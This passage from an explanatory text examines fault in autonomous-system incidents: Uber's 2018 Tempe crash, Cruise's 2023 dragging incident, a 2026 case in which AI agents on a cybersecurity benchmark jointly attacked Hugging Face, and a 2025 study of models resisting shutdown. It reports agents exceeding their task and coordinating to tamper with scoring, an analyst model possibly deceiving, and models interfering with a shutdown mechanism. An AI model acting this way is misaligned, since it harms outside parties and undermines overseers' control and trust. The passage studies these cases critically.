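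The last column compares Uber with itself at a later time, so the later Uber is a surrogate. It shows that the alternatives were technically possible, but not that they would have been easy in March 2018. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It reported that false alarms had not increased without the delay, but this finding applies only to those speeds.

The NTSB attributed these choices to an inadequate safety culture. That phrase nearly restates the criticism, but the details behind it help explain the choices. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, so assessing the combined risk was nobody's main job. Each decision had an engineering or operational reason, and each made the car more dependent on one person's attention.

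Uber knew about several of the risks individually. It trained operators to deal with pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators they routinely met them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it also caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. The case therefore looks more like the known risk in the earlier example than like the honest error, although the evidence does not show that managers foresaw this combination of failures.

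The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The contrasts do not support ranking the operator above the company as a cause, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's automatic braking might have too if Uber had not disabled it.

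The agency does not assign legal fault, and American law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Investigators got these answers from the car's logs, a replay of its sensor data, video, simulations, road tests, company documents and interviews, not from the kinds of explanation methods described in earlier sections. The logs were unusually informative because the software recorded its classifications and predictions as separate steps. A system that went straight from camera images to steering and braking might have left no such record.

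### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to a technical analysis reported by Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then drove forward with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

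Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media. Engineering data could show why the taxi moved, but explaining why Cruise told regulators what it did required company records and employees' accounts.

#### Why the taxi moved

Someone who asks why the taxi hit the woman rather than missing her will learn mostly about the driver who threw her into its path. Cruise's responsibility is clearer if they ask why the taxi then pulled over rather than staying still. Carrier Management (2024) summarises three errors that Exponent identified: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's position.

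Together, these errors led the taxi to continue instead of making an emergency stop. It treated the collision as a side impact and tried to get out of the traffic. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car can cause another one. A factual explanation could make the manoeuvre sound reasonable by saying that the taxi detected a collision and moved out of the way. Asking why it moved rather than staying still reveals that it had not recognised that someone was trapped underneath.

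The failure to locate the woman matters most for fault. A car that detects a person underneath it should stay where it is, even if its estimate of the impact's direction or its own position is wrong. The other two errors help explain the software's wrong decision, but correcting them would not have removed the need to check for a trapped person. In November 2023, Cruise recalled its fleet to change how the software responded after collisions.

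Exponent based its conclusions on a second-by-second reconstruction of the accident. As in Tempe, this was an engineering analysis of recorded data and did not depend on feature attribution or a search for counterfactual inputs.

#### Why Cruise left out the dragging

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. The foil is a company that told the regulator everything it knew about the taxi's movements.

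As part of its explanation, Cruise said it had tried to send regulators a full 45-second video, but that only part of it got through because of internet problems, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). This could explain why regulators did not see the dragging on video, but not why nobody at Cruise told them about it.

Quinn Emanuel explained that employees had meant to rely on the video to show what happened. Cruise's leaders were also preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed the taxi, rather than the other car, for the accident. They were defending the company over who hit the woman first, but regulators also needed to know what the taxi did next. The law firm criticised poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive them.

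Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's, so it does little to show whether people at GM influenced what Cruise disclosed.

Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted the dragging, which a poor internet connection cannot explain. In November 2024, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That makes the omission much more serious than Quinn Emanuel's account suggested. Even a careful explanation of a company's motives by an outside firm may need revising, especially when the company is the firm's client.

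The two failures call for separate judgments of fault, because software that kept the taxi still would not have made employees more open with regulators, and full disclosure the next morning would not have helped the woman under the taxi. After both failures, the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

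### Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research.

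In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their work would be scored, so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to the tasks.

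Both motives lead to cheating, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the solutions better might stop an agent that wants to copy them. It would do much less to stop one that already has an answer and wants the scoring program to accept it.

#### The evidence for the motive

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They used other AI agents to examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts.

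Those figures do little to support the contrast. An agent could have several motives, so at least 86 of the 100 must have had both. Like the crow's beak, an interest in the scoring program was present in nearly every case, whichever motive mattered more. The analysis of each agent's main motive is more relevant. About 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand or gain access to the scoring program, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records.

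Each task required the agents to obtain a secret piece of data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Better evidence is that, before the attack, they had already found a way to work out this data for any task without exploiting the weakness. They did not expect this to be enough, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had used the wrong method. Stealing an answer would therefore have given them only what they already had, while learning how the scoring worked might have helped them get credit for it.

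This argument does not depend on how an AI sorted the transcripts. It also fits the agents' earlier behaviour, since most of their communication before the attack was about making cheating look legitimate. Many were confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to think there was a legitimate solution to steal.

Some evidence points the other way. Agents first became interested in Hugging Face when one of them noticed a restricted collection of another model's attempts at similar tasks. Another agent, which became an important coordinator, hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its exact task. Such records could serve either purpose, because a successful attempt might both contain a solution and show what the scoring program accepted. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate. They also found that many agents had no clear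 plan and just hoped to find something useful.

Scoring was probably the more common main motive, but the evidence does not establish the proportions precisely. The researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail. The 100 agents had all joined at about the same time and may not represent those that started the attack. A model's stated reasons also may not be what drove its actions.

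Another weakness is that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst, a model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. This might have made the agents' conduct look better than it was, though the reason it would favour one form of cheating over the other is less obvious.

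An experiment could have separated the motives more clearly. Researchers could tell one group of agents that nobody would check their method and another that somebody would, then compare how often each tried to break in. If the agents wanted to learn about the scoring, the first group should have much less reason to try. The original agents were wrong about the check, because OpenAI had not set up the scoring program to read transcripts. They could have passed by submitting the answers they had worked out.

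The investigators could not run this experiment on the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that the team seemed unable to run any experiments that removed one factor at a time. The evidence therefore consists of transcripts, messages and AI classifications of them. Nobody used an explanation method to examine the model's internal workings.

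#### What the motive means for fault

The agents' motive does not excuse the attack. Their instructions limited them to the intended weakness, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not part of the task. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. At least one other agent refused to join, so participation was not inevitable.

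An investigator who wants to judge the people responsible needs foils for OpenAI's own decisions. Why did the company use a benchmark in which an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be exploited as intended, rather than remove those tasks? Why could supposedly isolated agents communicate? Why did training produce agents that would attack an outside company rather than accept a failed task?

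Wijk and colleagues partly answered the questions about the benchmark and communication. They found that impossible tasks encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat, and that a shared software service let the agents contact one another. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how well the company's safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. The finding about motive can help developers prevent a similar attack, but it cannot show whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

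### A motive that researchers could test

A smaller case from 2025 shows what an experiment can add. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working through a series of problems. One interpretation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined another possibility, that the models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more.

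The researchers read the reasoning of a Gemini model in the same situation and found that it seemed intent on finishing its work. When they changed the instructions to say plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over completing the problems, the model stopped resisting. They used only transcripts and an edited prompt, with no special explanation method.

The result supports ambiguity rather than self-preservation as the explanation, because the edit removed the conflict between the instructions but left the threat of shutdown in place. A model strongly motivated to stay running should have kept resisting. The test can't rule out a weaker self-preserving tendency that a direct order overrode. It also doesn't settle the question for every model, since Palisade later reported that some others still resisted at times under clearer instructions.

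Ambiguity about what was allowed explains the Hugging Face attack much less well, since many of the agents acknowledged they were exceeding their task. Repeating the rule more clearly might have changed little, so telling the agents the truth about the scoring would have been a better test of why they broke the rule.
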